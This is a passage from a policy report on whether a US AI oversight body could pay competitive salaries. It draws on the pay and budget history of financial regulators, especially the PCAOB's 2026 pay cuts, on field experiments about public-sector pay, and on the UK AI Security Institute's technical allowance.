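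Higher pay did not fill the SEC's vacancies by itself either. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress funded several hundred more staff, but the agency struggled to hire them quickly under the ordinary selection procedures. In 2003 Congress passed another law so that the SEC could recruit accountants, economists and examiners faster. Higher pay also cannot fix every problem that makes staff leave. In a 2013 review, GAO described low morale and distrust of management at the SEC, eleven years after staff had gained pay parity.

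In 2007, GAO looked at ten financial regulators and found that few employees had moved between them since 1990. Congress had hoped for this, but no one knows how many would have moved without the pay-comparability duty. Separate research has examined whether higher pay attracts better staff.

Some agencies that can pay outside civil-service scales are part of government departments. The Office of Financial Research's *Compensation and Benefits* says the office, a research unit inside the Treasury, has its own pay programme instead of the General Schedule. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is also part of the Treasury. Congress could give the same freedom to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

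The simplest way to exempt an AI overseer from civil-service pay scales would be to add it to the comparability list, since the wording has existed for decades. But this would tie the salaries of AI specialists to those of bank examiners. The Fed's senior supervision analysts earn at most $250,400, while the lowest salary for security engineers in OpenAI's 2025 visa filings was $310,000. To match that, the Fed would have to put an engineer on the same grade as a division director. OPM's new $400,000 exception for national security posts already exceeds the salary the Fed advertised for a director. A clause requiring the overseer to survey pay at labs and independent evaluators, and to explain publicly any gap it chose to leave, would suit its purpose better.

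### The Bank of England and Singapore

The Bank of England is outside the British civil service, and a committee of its non-executive directors sets the governor's pay. Andrew Bailey became governor in 2020 on a salary of £495,000, roughly three times the prime minister's. Unlike the head of the Fed, the governor therefore does not earn less than senior staff.

The Bank's freedom to set pay also has informal limits. In 2017 some of its support staff went on strike over a pay settlement of about 1%, the government's cap for public employees at the time, although the cap did not legally bind the Bank. In March 2026 the Bank announced layoffs from a workforce of 5,700, according to the Washington Free Beacon. A levy on banks and insurers funds much of its supervisory work, but, as at the Fed, outside funding has not removed the pressure to economise.

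Singapore has less need to exempt its regulator from civil-service pay scales because its government tries to pay competitively across the public service. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, is a statutory board that employs its own staff. The wider policy is most visible in ministers' pay. A 2012 white paper, *Salaries for a Capable and Committed Government*, tied an entry-level minister's pay to the median income of the 1,000 highest-earning citizens, with a 40% discount for public service, which came to S$1.1 million a year.

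Singapore's approach avoids the resentment that comes from singling out one agency for higher pay, but few other democracies would accept it. Even a Singaporean minister's S$1.1 million, about US$850,000, is well below the roughly US$1.3 million that Anthropic spends on its average employee.

### How far the comparison with central banks holds

Central banks hire good people for less than banks pay, but they mainly recruit economists and bank examiners. An AI overseer may not be able to do the same, because AI researchers' careers are different.

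The Fed competes with universities for many of its researchers, and it can attract them with time to publish and access to confidential data. Bessent has mocked this research work as a guaranteed income for academic economists. Computer science departments also employ AI researchers, but they cannot afford the computing power to train frontier models. Anyone who wants to do that work has to join one of a few companies, all of which pay in shares. An AI overseer therefore competes mainly with labs for these researchers, who may find $250,400 low even if an economist would find it attractive.

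Much of what senior central bank staff know is also worth more inside the institution than outside it. The Fed's advertisement for a division director calls for 15 years' work experience and expertise in how the Reserve Banks are run, how US payment systems work and which rules apply to them. A commercial bank would value some of that, but probably not enough to compete hard on salary. Skill in training or testing large models is useful to every AI lab, so someone who gained it at an overseer could move to any of them immediately.

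A bank examiner learns accounting, banking law and how to judge a loan book, and can use most of this for decades. That makes it worthwhile for the Fed to hire a graduate and spend several years training her. Pensions reward those who stay, as unvested shares do at a lab. Knowledge of frontier AI seems to go out of date much faster, and researchers who expect their skills to earn a premium for only a few more years have little reason to value a pension they will draw decades from now.

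The Fed also attracts many applicants. In January 2026 it estimated that 32,600 people would fill in its initial application form, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Refreshes Job Apps for Easier Applicant Experience* (2026). The estimate covers every kind of job, so it does not show how many qualified economists apply. Even so, the Fed can replace examiners who leave, because several other agencies and thousands of banks employ people with the same training. Far fewer people have worked on a frontier model, and most of them are at the firms the overseer would supervise.

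These differences matter most for researchers who could build a frontier model themselves, and less for people who design tests, check a lab's security or judge its evidence. Many of these people could come from cyber-security, universities or non-profit evaluators. Equity is rare there and a salary of $250,000 would compare well with other offers, so the Fed's scale could be close to enough for them.

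The SEC before 2002 may be a better guide than the Fed to what an AI overseer would face, because many of the SEC's lawyers and accountants left to work for the industry they regulated, where they could double their pay. Congress tried a bolder remedy later in 2002 by creating an audit regulator outside the government and letting it pay salaries close to those of the accounting firms it inspects.

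## What happened when the US audit regulator paid near-market salaries?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. From 2009 to 2025 it paid its chair $672,676 a year, about four times the salary of the head of the SEC, which supervises it. In 2026 the chair's pay fell by more than half. The SEC, which approves the PCAOB's budget, had a new chairman who had objected to the board's high salaries since 2007. Congress had not changed the law that permits them.

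### A regulator outside the government

Before 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves through their professional association. The Enron and WorldCom scandals discredited that arrangement, and Congress replaced it with the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board registers audit firms, inspects them every year or every three years, writes auditing standards and disciplines firms that break them. The SEC appoints its five members for staggered five-year terms.

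According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, Congress made the PCAOB a private non-profit corporation, modelled on the bodies through which stock exchanges police their own members. Its staff are therefore not government employees for most legal purposes. Government Executive's *Job Protection, the Constitution and Federal Pay* (2010) quotes the Court's view that this lets the board recruit from the private sector at salaries far above the government's. *Putting Power Back Into Separation* explains that, besides competitive pay, Congress wanted the board to be independent of the accounting profession, have its own funding and be harder for members of Congress to interfere with. In return, the SEC got close control over the board, including a yearly vote on its budget and fee.

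That control tightened in 2010. A campaign group and a small Nevada accounting firm had argued in court that the board was unconstitutional, and they used its pay as evidence. Strauss (2009), in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, quotes their complaint that board members earned "roughly four times" as much as their supposed superiors at the SEC. The Supreme Court let the board continue but struck down the rule that the SEC could remove members only for good cause. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will, as well as reject their budget.

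### Who pays the fee

The PCAOB gets most of its money from the accounting support fee, a charge on listed companies and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves). For 2026 the fee is $306.0 million. Listed companies pay $280.3 million and broker-dealers pay $25.7 million (SEC, 2026). The law divides the companies' share by market value, so the largest companies pay the most.

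The audit firms that the PCAOB inspects do not pay the support fee. They pay registration and annual fees, which reduced the support fee by only about $1.3 million in the PCAOB's *2025 Budget*. An audit firm therefore can't put much pressure on the board by complaining about its own bill. The cost of the support fee is also spread thinly. When the fee went up for 2025, Williams, the board's chair at the time, expected the typical company to pay only about $100 more, according to *Chair Williams' Statement Before the SEC Open Commission Meeting*.

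An AI overseer would find this hard to copy. If it charged the frontier labs, a handful of companies would share the bill, and each would have a reason to fight it. Charging the many businesses that use AI would keep each bill small, but they might fairly object to paying for the inspection of OpenAI.

The fee has opponents even though it is spread thinly. In *Statement at Open Meeting on 2016 PCAOB Budget*, SEC commissioner Piwowar (2016) called it a tax levied by a non-profit, and he voted against the budget because he thought the fee was too high. The PCAOB is private but still subject to federal budget law. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that a 2011 statute on automatic spending cuts requires the board to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. This does little harm in practice, because the board could also use $22.8 million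 it had held back the year before.

### What the board members and the staff cost

The PCAOB paid well from the start. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2005), a think tank that campaigns against regulation, called the first chair's salary "princely".

| Year | Chair | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $556,000 | $452,000 |
| 2007 | $633,450 | $515,000 |
| 2008 | $654,353 | $531,995 |
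| 2009 to 2025 | $672,676 | $546,891 |
| 2026 (expected) | about $323,000 | about $317,000 |

Reports differ on what the other members earned before the 2026 cut. Jenkins (2025), in *PCAOB*, gives $574,000, while Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, gives $546,891. Ho's figure is almost certainly right. A chart in the SEC's *2007 Salary Comparisons* (2007) lists members' 2008 pay as $531,995, and a 2.8% rise brings that to $546,891. The same rise brings the chair's 2008 salary to within two dollars of $672,676. Members would have needed a 7.9% rise to reach $574,000, when the chair got 2.8%. Jenkins's number is probably $547,000 with two digits swapped. Crowell & Moring's *Sarbanes-Oxley Survives but Supreme Court Bolsters Discretion to Remove PCAOB Members*, a law firm's note on the 2010 decision, also gives $547,000.

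The salaries then stayed the same for 16 years while consumer prices rose by roughly half, so the members' pay had lost about a third of its value before anyone cut it.

The five salaries together came to about $2.9 million in 2025, or 0.7% of the PCAOB's $399.7 million budget. The division that registers and inspects audit firms had a budget of $177.1 million. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Approves 2025 Budget* (2024) reports personnel costs of $300 million for the PCAOB's 945 planned positions, or about $317,000 per position, including benefits, payroll taxes and recruitment. This average covers inspectors, lawyers and support staff, so it gives a rough idea of what such a workforce costs but does not show an inspector's take-home pay. It is a little over two-thirds of what Anthropic spends per employee before stock.

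### The argument about overpaid regulators

Paul Atkins joined the SEC as a commissioner in 2002 and helped set up the PCAOB. In December 2007 he voted against its 2008 budget because it gave board members a 3.3% rise. In *Statement at Open Meeting to Consider PCAOB's Proposed 2008 Budget*, Atkins (2007) compared the PCAOB chair's pay of $633,450 with $400,000 for the president of the United States, $187,000 for the chair of the Federal Reserve and an average of $258,000 for the heads of large non-profits. He added that the PCAOB chair earned more than all the sitting SEC commissioners combined.

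Atkins also had a legal argument. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows competitive pay for the board's staff. Earlier drafts in both houses of Congress would also have told the board to match private-sector pay for its members, but Congress left that out of the final law. The PCAOB replied that it would lose its independence if the SEC could set its members' salaries. This was awkward because the board was also telling the courts that the SEC had "pervasive" control over it. Atkins said nobody would check the members' pay if the SEC did not.

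He also explained why the salaries were so high. In 2002 the SEC decided not to base them on pay at the body that then regulated stockbrokers, where some people earned over $1 million, and used the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) as the benchmark instead. But the FASB had to keep raising pay to attract technical experts to its offices in Connecticut, and the PCAOB's salaries followed, even though PCAOB members did not need the same expertise. By law, no more than two of the five could be certified public accountants. A clause that tied the pay of an AI overseer's leaders to pay at the labs could likewise raise their salaries to match expertise they do not need.

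His weakest argument was that the SEC had never had trouble finding good board members. It had recruited them at more than $500,000 a year, so its record did not show how many would accept less. His comparison with presidents and Fed chairs is also limited, because those jobs bring fame and power that few people associate with audit regulation. Still, he asked only for a freeze in 2007, and the salaries he objected to were far above those of almost anyone else in public life.

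The PCAOB's defenders mostly talked about its inspectors. In the PCAOB's *Statement on Consideration of 2008 Budget*, a board member pointed to fierce competition for talent and to the auditing experience the board required of its inspectors. A year later the PCAOB (2008) made the same case for spending almost 72% of its budget on personnel, citing the cost of hiring "veteran auditors" in particular. An inspector has to challenge an experienced partner's judgment on questions such as whether a company has overvalued its loans. Most people who can do that learned how at an audit firm, and the large firms pay well.

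This is a good argument for paying inspectors well, but Atkins had already accepted it. He said in the same speech that technical staff were hard to attract and keep, and that the budget rightly gave them salaries comparable to what they could earn elsewhere. Defending the members' pay required a different argument, such as the need for leaders with specialist knowledge or the difficulty of managing people who earn much more than you do. The second problem does not seem serious at the Fed, where division directors earn more than the chair.

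### From abolition bid to pay cut

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. Its staff would presumably have moved to SEC pay, which is not pegged to pay at the accounting firms. Senators dropped the provision after the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a bill of this kind, which can pass with a simple majority only if its contents are mainly about money. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) describes the later pay cuts as another setback for a board that had only just survived.

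Atkins had returned to the SEC by then as its chairman. In July 2025, while inviting applications for seats on the board, he said he expected the SEC to look at members' pay when it reviewed the next budget. The PCAOB offered a 20% cut that autumn. In December its members voted unanimously for larger cuts of 52% for the chair and 42% for the others, and the SEC approved them on 22 January 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
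|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | down 9.4% |
| Accounting support fee | $374.9 million | $306.0 million | down 18.4% |
| Personnel costs (budgeted) | $300 million | $272.9 million | down 9.0% |
| Staff at end of year | 864 | 817 (planned) | down 5.4% |

Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, presented the pay cut as the answer to his 2007 complaint and said it brought board members closer to an "ethos of public service". The cut saves about $1.3 million a year, roughly 3% of the $37.6 million budget reduction. Most of the rest comes from spending less on staff. The fee fell by more than the budget, probably because the PCAOB had money left over from 2025.

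The headcount figures understate the change because the PCAOB was already well below its planned staffing before the new budget began. It had planned for 945 positions at the end of 2025 but had 864 people. In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, George Botic, then acting chair, described the budget as a continuation of cost-cutting already under way. If the board ends 2026 with 817 staff, it will be almost 14% below its plan for the previous year.

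Some people wanted deeper cuts. According to Ho's account of the December meeting, one departing board member pointed out that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and that since 2018 the PCAOB had spent on average over 7% less than it had asked for. This is a fair criticism of its budgeting, but the board members' salaries had little to do with the growth in cost, since they did not change in those years.

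As well as cutting board members' pay, the PCAOB reduced the salaries of its highest-paid staff, though not those of most employees, and set aside money for consultants to review its pay strategy. Atkins distinguished in 2007 between board members and technical staff. That distinction has so far protected the typical inspector's pay, but perhaps not that of the most senior experts.

### Did the high pay improve inspections?

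In 2024 the PCAOB expected to inspect 232 firms and 930 audits. Its inspectors had long auditing careers and its senior staff rarely left, according to a commentator whom Jenkins (2026) summarises. We would hope for this from good pay, but it does not show that the inspections were better than lower-paid staff could have done.

The best-known measure of the PCAOB's results, the share of inspected audits found deficient, is hard to interpret. Peirce (2023), *Twenty Years, Forty %?*, was written by an SEC commissioner who was voting on the board's $385 million budget. She asked how well the board was doing its job if its inspectors still expected to find about 40% of the audits they reviewed deficient, twenty years after it opened. A high rate may mean that the PCAOB has failed to make auditors more careful, but it may also mean that its inspectors are good at finding mistakes or pick the riskiest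 audits to review. An overseer that tests AI models would face the same problem, since it could report more dangerous abilities either because its testers had improved or because the models had become more dangerous.

The PCAOB paid high salaries from its first year, so there is also no period of low pay to compare with, and no other audit regulator inspects the same firms with lower-paid staff. Good pay did not stop a few employees from leaking inspection plans to the audit firm KPMG, where they had taken or wanted jobs.

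### Have the cuts done harm?

The SEC has filled the board at the lower salaries. It appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired auditor from the accounting firm EY, as chair, along with three new members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that they replaced people with experience of running federal financial regulators. The last of them, Kyle Hauptman, took office in August 2026 (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*). Candidates had known since the previous July that the pay might fall. This supports Atkins's view that about $320,000 is enough to attract people to a prominent post, at least if they have already earned well elsewhere or come from public jobs that pay less.

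Lower pay could still change who applies. Jenkins's commentator worried that it might keep out people with the specialist knowledge the board needs. A retired partner of a large audit firm can afford the pay cut more easily than a mid-career partner, but may also be more sympathetic to the firms. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* predicted that the new board's agenda would reflect more of the profession's views. Since the SEC chose the members and wanted a lighter approach, the agenda would probably have shifted that way at any salary.

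There is much less evidence about the staff. Barbara Vanich, the chief auditor, left in July 2026 after 17 years (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB chief auditor Barbara Vanich to depart*). She was senior enough for the pay cuts to have affected her, but there is no evidence that they were why she left, and people often leave when a new chair arrives. The PCAOB was also reorganising several offices and planning to close the one that represented investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). None of this shows whether ordinary inspectors are leaving faster than before or whether they are harder to replace.

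Botic promised that the 2026 budget would pay for all the inspections the law requires, including those of Chinese and Hong Kong firms at current levels. But Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's internal system for catching errors. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the SEC approved changes to the relevant rule on 2 November 2026. If the PCAOB reviews fewer audits in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether it lacked the staff or preferred the new method, because having less money would itself be a reason to prefer a method that needs fewer veteran inspectors.

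So harm is unproven after less than a year. The PCAOB's private status may even have spared it larger staff cuts. The Trump administration's buyouts and layoffs helped shrink the SEC's staff by 15% from early 2025, and by up to 40% in some offices, including the one that deals with accounting. The PCAOB was outside that programme and planned to lose about 5% of its staff in 2026.

### Whoever approves the budget controls the pay

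Congress wrote a competitive-pay provision into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and it remains there. Kara Stein, one of the members who approved the cuts, called it essential to regulating a complex profession. But the Act only permits the PCAOB to pay competitive salaries and does not require the SEC to approve a budget that funds them. Under the same provision, Atkins could not get even a freeze as one of several commissioners in 2007, but got a cut of half as chairman in 2026.

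The Fed is better protected because its Board of Governors does not need another agency's approval for its budget. An AI overseer is unlikely to get that much freedom, and for good reason, because a body that sets its own salaries and charges companies for them should answer to someone. But if the overseer answers to a commerce secretary who wants the labs to grow quickly, the value of its pay-scale exemption will depend on the secretary's opinion of the overseer.

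A cut like the PCAOB's would be harder to make if both the overseer and the body that approves its budget had a legal duty to survey outside pay and explain any gap. The law could also put the director on an ordinary public salary, which would have left Atkins without most of the material for his chart. A hostile approver could still cut the number of posts instead. The PCAOB has adopted a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is about 12% below its 2025 budget, and the SEC still has to approve it.

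## Does higher pay get a regulator better people?

Higher pay usually gets a public employer more applicants. In a large Mexican experiment, it also attracted more capable ones, who cared at least as much about public service. But the higher salary in that experiment was only slightly more than applicants had earned in their last jobs, whereas an AI overseer could double its salaries and still pay far less than a lab. The PCAOB paid well from its first year, so its history offers no period of lower pay for comparison. Field experiments and research on pay in finance provide better evidence, though none of the experiments involved regulators.

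### Why money might attract the wrong people

Economists usually assume that a person takes a public job if the salary, plus whatever she values about serving the public, is worth more to her than her best alternative. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, use a version in which more able people have better alternatives. In that version, a higher salary attracts more applicants and raises their average ability, because it draws in some people whose alternatives were previously too good to give up.

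The effect on motivation is harder to predict. Suppose several engineers could each earn $300,000 elsewhere. If the government pays $200,000, it attracts only those who value public service at $100,000 a year or more. At $280,000, it also attracts those who value it at as little as $20,000, so average motivation falls. But higher pay raises average motivation if abler people are also more public-spirited and, as ability increases, outside offers rise faster than the value people place on public service. The ablest and most motivated people then turn down a low salary but accept a higher one.

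The result also depends on which applicants the employer hires. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) point out in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* that a very able person who applies for a modest public job is giving up a lot, so she is probably highly motivated even if the job also has good career prospects. An employer that hires only the most able applicants may therefore get staff who are just as motivated, even when better rewards attract applicants who are more self-interested on average.

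### The regulator as a training ground

Regulators may end up with less skilled staff even when people like working for them. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) shows why, using a model in which workers choose between banking and regulation and get an extra benefit from being a regulator, such as a sense of purpose.

Suppose a strong analyst does twice as much work as a weaker one, and banks pay the strong one $1 million and the weaker one $500,000. Each would accept $200,000 less to work for the regulator. The regulator can then get the same amount of work from one strong analyst for $800,000 or from two weaker ones for $600,000, so it hires the weaker ones. This result holds as long as the extra benefit of public work is larger than what a banker can expect to gain from misconduct.

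A bigger budget would let the regulator hire more people and supervise more, but its staff would still be less skilled on average than bankers. When the industry booms, banks raise their offers and the regulator loses its most skilled people first. The SEC's high turnover at the end of the dot-com boom fits this, although turnover figures don't show whether the best people left.

In a longer version of the model, some young people join the regulator to learn. Those who become highly skilled then move to a bank, and the others stay. This happens only if changing jobs is hard enough to keep the less skilled from moving too, but not so hard that nobody leaves. The prospect of moving to a bank also helps the regulator recruit, so blocking such moves would force it to pay young staff more.

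It is doubtful that an AI overseer can replace one strong analyst with two weaker ones. Bond and Glode acknowledge that their results depend on some substitution of this kind. The assumption seems reasonable for routine work, since two average examiners can check more loan files than one good one. But if a lab's test has failed to bring out a dangerous ability, ten reviewers who know little about elicitation may all miss the problem. An AI overseer therefore has a stronger reason to pay for a few very able people than the regulator in their model does.

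Bond and Glode also sketch why people might move from industry to government. If an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, she will give up more salary for work she finds worthwhile. That is the logic behind recruiting Anthropic employees who have sold some of their shares. Bond and Glode did not develop the idea fully or test it on data.

### Experiments in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda

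In 2011 Mexico's government recruited 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. It advertised the job at 5,000 pesos a month (about US$500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and at 3,750 pesos at the other 41, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Applicants took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and attitudes to public service.

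The sites with the higher wage received 26% more applications. Their applicants had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test, or about 3 points on the usual IQ scale. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on public service motivation. The differences are modest, but critics of high public pay would expect the higher wage to attract less motivated applicants.

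People were also more likely to accept a job offer at the higher wage, with 58% accepting compared with 43% at the lower one. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that each 1% increase in the wage let the government fill about 2% more posts. At the lower wage, candidates were much less likely to accept a job in the least developed municipalities, but at the higher wage a municipality's level of development made no difference. Higher pay might also offset the drawbacks of an overseer's jobs, including slow hiring and low prestige. The researchers did not examine whether the better-paid recruits did better work.

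The Zambian experiment did measure performance on the job, but it varied career prospects instead of pay. In 2010 the government was hiring two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. In half of the 48 districts, posters described the job as the start of a civil-service career. In the other half, they described it as a way to serve the community. None of the posters mentioned a salary. All the recruits then trained together for a year and received the same information about careers, so any later difference in performance should reflect who had applied.

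On average, the career posters drew applicants who were more able but less concerned with helping others. But the most able applicants were equally public-spirited in both groups, and the selection panels mostly hired from these. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight children under five was 25% lower in the places they served. Recruits also did not treat the job as a quick route to something better. Nine years later, only 5 of the programme's original 307 health workers had applied for the training that leads to a more senior post.

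The main evidence that higher pay can put off the right people comes from Uganda. When the development organisation BRAC was recruiting women there as community health promoters in 2012, Deserranno varied how much candidates expected to earn (*Financial Incentives as Signals*, 2019). One experiment, with 6,845 women, tested how expected pay changed their view of the job, and another, with 4,863, tested who applied. Higher expected pay attracted 36% more applicants, according to a research institute's summary, and made it easier to fill vacancies. But candidates took it as a sign that the job did less for the community, and the most socially motivated women, who tended to stay longer and perform better, became less likely to apply.

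### What carries over to an AI overseer

The Ugandan job combined health work with selling, so high earnings could easily have suggested that the women would mostly be doing the latter. The Mexican agents would work for the federal government on local public services, so the purpose of their job was clearer. This probably explains much of the difference, although the experiments also differed in country, employer and type of applicant.

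People who apply to an AI overseer will usually know what it does, and some will have read its reports. A salary of $300,000 is unlikely to make them think it does little for the public. I therefore expect the overseer's experience to be closer to Mexico's than to Uganda's.

The Zambian result depended on selection panels that could recognise ability. A new overseer may struggle with this, because only someone who understands elicitation can judge an expert in it. If the overseer raises salaries before it has such people on its hiring panels, it will attract better applicants but be unable to pick the best of them. It may therefore be worth paying more for the first few technical appointments than for later ones.

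Ashraf and colleagues also found that health promoters in Uganda who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out over two years. An overseer that advertises high salaries and then loses the budget for them, as any body in the PCAOB's position could, might keep fewer people than one that had promised less.

None of these jobs required rare technical skills. In the Zambian communities, just over half of the people with the necessary schooling were out of work or in unpaid work, while a good AI evaluator may have several well-paid offers. The experiments support the general claim that pay and prospects change who applies, but we can learn little about AI evaluators from their percentages.

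Dal Bó and colleagues also cite a 1988 study by the economist Alan Krueger, who found that US federal jobs attracted more and better applicants when federal pay was higher relative to private pay. He used data from the 1950s to the 1980s. The pay differences were not assigned at random, so the study may overstate the effect of pay. A recession, for example, could hold down private pay and also make secure government jobs more attractive.

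### What finance shows about competing with industry

US financial regulators have faced the closest version of the overseer's problem. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compares pay in finance with the rest of the private sector from 1909 to 2006. Until 1990, finance workers earned about the same as people with similar education elsewhere. By 2006, they earned 50% more on average. Top executives in finance earned 10 times as much as the best-paid career regulators in 1980 and over 60 times as much in 2005, or 40 times without bonuses.

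Philippon and Reshef concluded that regulators could not attract and keep highly skilled financial workers, and suggested that this might explain regulatory failures before the 2008 crisis. Reshef said in a University of Virginia news report on the research that regulators' salaries must be competitive with private-sector wages.

The pay figures are strong evidence of a gap, but much weaker evidence of how it affected regulators. Philippon and Reshef did not use them to test whether regulators had become less skilled or left more often. They also measured regulators' pay by the government-wide scale for senior managers, although several bank regulators and the SEC had their own pay scales by 2005. The true ratio at those agencies was probably lower, but even if a regulator paid twice the government-wide scale, chief executives would still have earned about 30 times as much as its senior managers.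 Chief executives are also a poor comparison because regulators mostly need people who would hold much less senior jobs in a bank.

The effect of the SEC's 2002 pay rise is also hard to judge. Turnover had already fallen when the dot-com boom ended, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, the effect of a weaker job market would look like an effect of the new pay scale.

Finance pay had become less certain, and more of it came later in a career. Philippon and Reshef estimate that a fairly cautious worker would therefore treat the 50% premium as if it were only 20% to 30%. They assume that she saves nothing, which probably exaggerates how much the risk would bother her.

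Lab shares should be discounted for the same reason. Suppose the discount removed half of the difference between Anthropic's average of $1.3 million per employee and the General Schedule ceiling of $197,200. The lab job would still be worth about $750,000 a year, nearly four times the ceiling. A safe salary helps an overseer compete, but it does not come close to making up the difference.

Strict regulation might reduce the pay gap. Finance lost skilled workers after the tighter rules of the 1930s, and its relative pay rose again after deregulation in the 1980s. If AI followed the same pattern, effective rules would eventually make experts cheaper to hire, but the overseer would need many of them before then to write and enforce the rules.

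### When a partial rise makes a difference

A pay rise changes the decisions only of people whose lowest acceptable salary lies between the old offer and the new one. Many candidates in Mexico were probably in that range, because the two offers were 3,750 and 5,000 pesos a month and applicants had earned 4,276 on average in their last job. If the Mexican estimate held for an overseer, raising salaries from $197,200 to $400,000 would attract about four and a half times as many recruits. That is almost certainly far too optimistic for people at frontier labs, because most of them would be giving up much more than $400,000.

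The table illustrates this with invented candidates. The first three would each give up $50,000 a year to work for the overseer, and the last candidate cares much more about the work. The three salaries are the General Schedule ceiling, the top of the Fed's range for senior supervision analysts, and OPM's exception for national security posts.

| Illustrative candidate | Pay in other job | Lowest pay she would accept | At $197,200 | At $250,400 | At $400,000 |
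|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher | $180,000 | $130,000 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Evaluator at a non-profit | $280,000 | $230,000 | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
| Lab security engineer, shares included | $700,000 | $650,000 | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| The same engineer, more committed to the work | $700,000 | $350,000 | Declines | Declines | Accepts |

Raising the salary to $250,400 is enough to recruit the non-profit evaluator, and raising it further to $400,000 is enough to recruit the committed engineer. Neither raise changes the ordinary lab engineer's decision. An overseer that judged its pay scale by how many people it hired from OpenAI might conclude that higher pay had failed, even if it had greatly improved the team in other ways.

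A partial pay rise therefore matters most for people choosing between a university, a non-profit and the government. But if the overseer recruits the best evaluators from a group like METR, the public gains less than the overseer does, because that group can then do less independent testing.

The overseer also has to pay the higher salary to people who would have come for less. Suppose it can hire 60 technical staff at $195,000 but needs to offer $400,000 to hire 100. Its annual pay bill rises from $11.7 million to $40 million, so each of the extra 40 people costs about $700,000 a year. It could save money by paying more only for the posts it cannot otherwise fill, but staff who do similar work for half the salary may then leave.

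A pay rise that attracts nobody from the labs could still help if it made existing staff stay longer. A team of 100 needs 50 recruits a year if people stay for two years on average, but only 33 if they stay for three. The overseer also loses the training it has paid for each time someone leaves. A smaller pay gap might persuade someone to wait another year before taking a lab's offer, although a lab that wanted them enough could easily raise it.

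The evidence supports paying more than the ordinary civil service does, but it doesn't show how much more. None of these studies tested what happens when a competing offer is several times larger, and there is less evidence on who stays than on who applies. An overseer with a pay-scale exemption could learn more by advertising similar posts at different salaries in successive rounds and recording who applied, what they had earned before and how long they stayed. A few dozen posts would give only rough results, but the results would come from the people the overseer needs to hire.

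## What have public AI bodies managed to pay, and whom have they hired?

Britain's AI Security Institute pays technical staff up to £145,000 a year, nearly twice the civil-service base salary at that level. It has hired about 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The US testing centre can pay about as much, but in autumn 2026 it had $10 million a year, no permanent director and no open posts. Pay ceilings therefore explain little of the difference between the two. The European Union's AI Office has much stronger legal powers than either, but it recruits technical staff on ordinary EU pay grades.

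### Britain's technical allowance

The AI Security Institute pays its technical staff the base salary for their civil-service grade plus a technical allowance that depends on the role and the person's experience. Its *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advert for researchers who could help to control future AI agents, gives the full pay scale.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
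| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so their pay differs only in the allowance. The institute can therefore pay more for a harder job even after the base salary has stopped rising. A US agency cannot do this for a team leader at the General Schedule ceiling.

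The employer also pays a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base salary. At the top level this comes to about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the allowance counted too. This may not matter much to a researcher who plans to stay for two years, but it makes the job less attractive to someone considering a whole career there.

The top salary is still £145,000, as it was in 2025, when the institute's adverts split it into £68,770 of base pay and £76,230 of allowance. Since then, the base has risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. A new recruit at this level gets about £1,700 more in pension contributions than one hired a year earlier.

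At the exchange rate in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), £145,000 is about $195,000, slightly less than the General Schedule ceiling of $197,200. So Britain's special arrangement lets its AI specialists earn about as much as the ordinary US federal maximum, and only the institute's senior leaders can earn more. The money probably goes further in London, where technology salaries are generally lower than in San Francisco, but the institute still has to compete with Google DeepMind, which is based there.

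### Hiring without open competition

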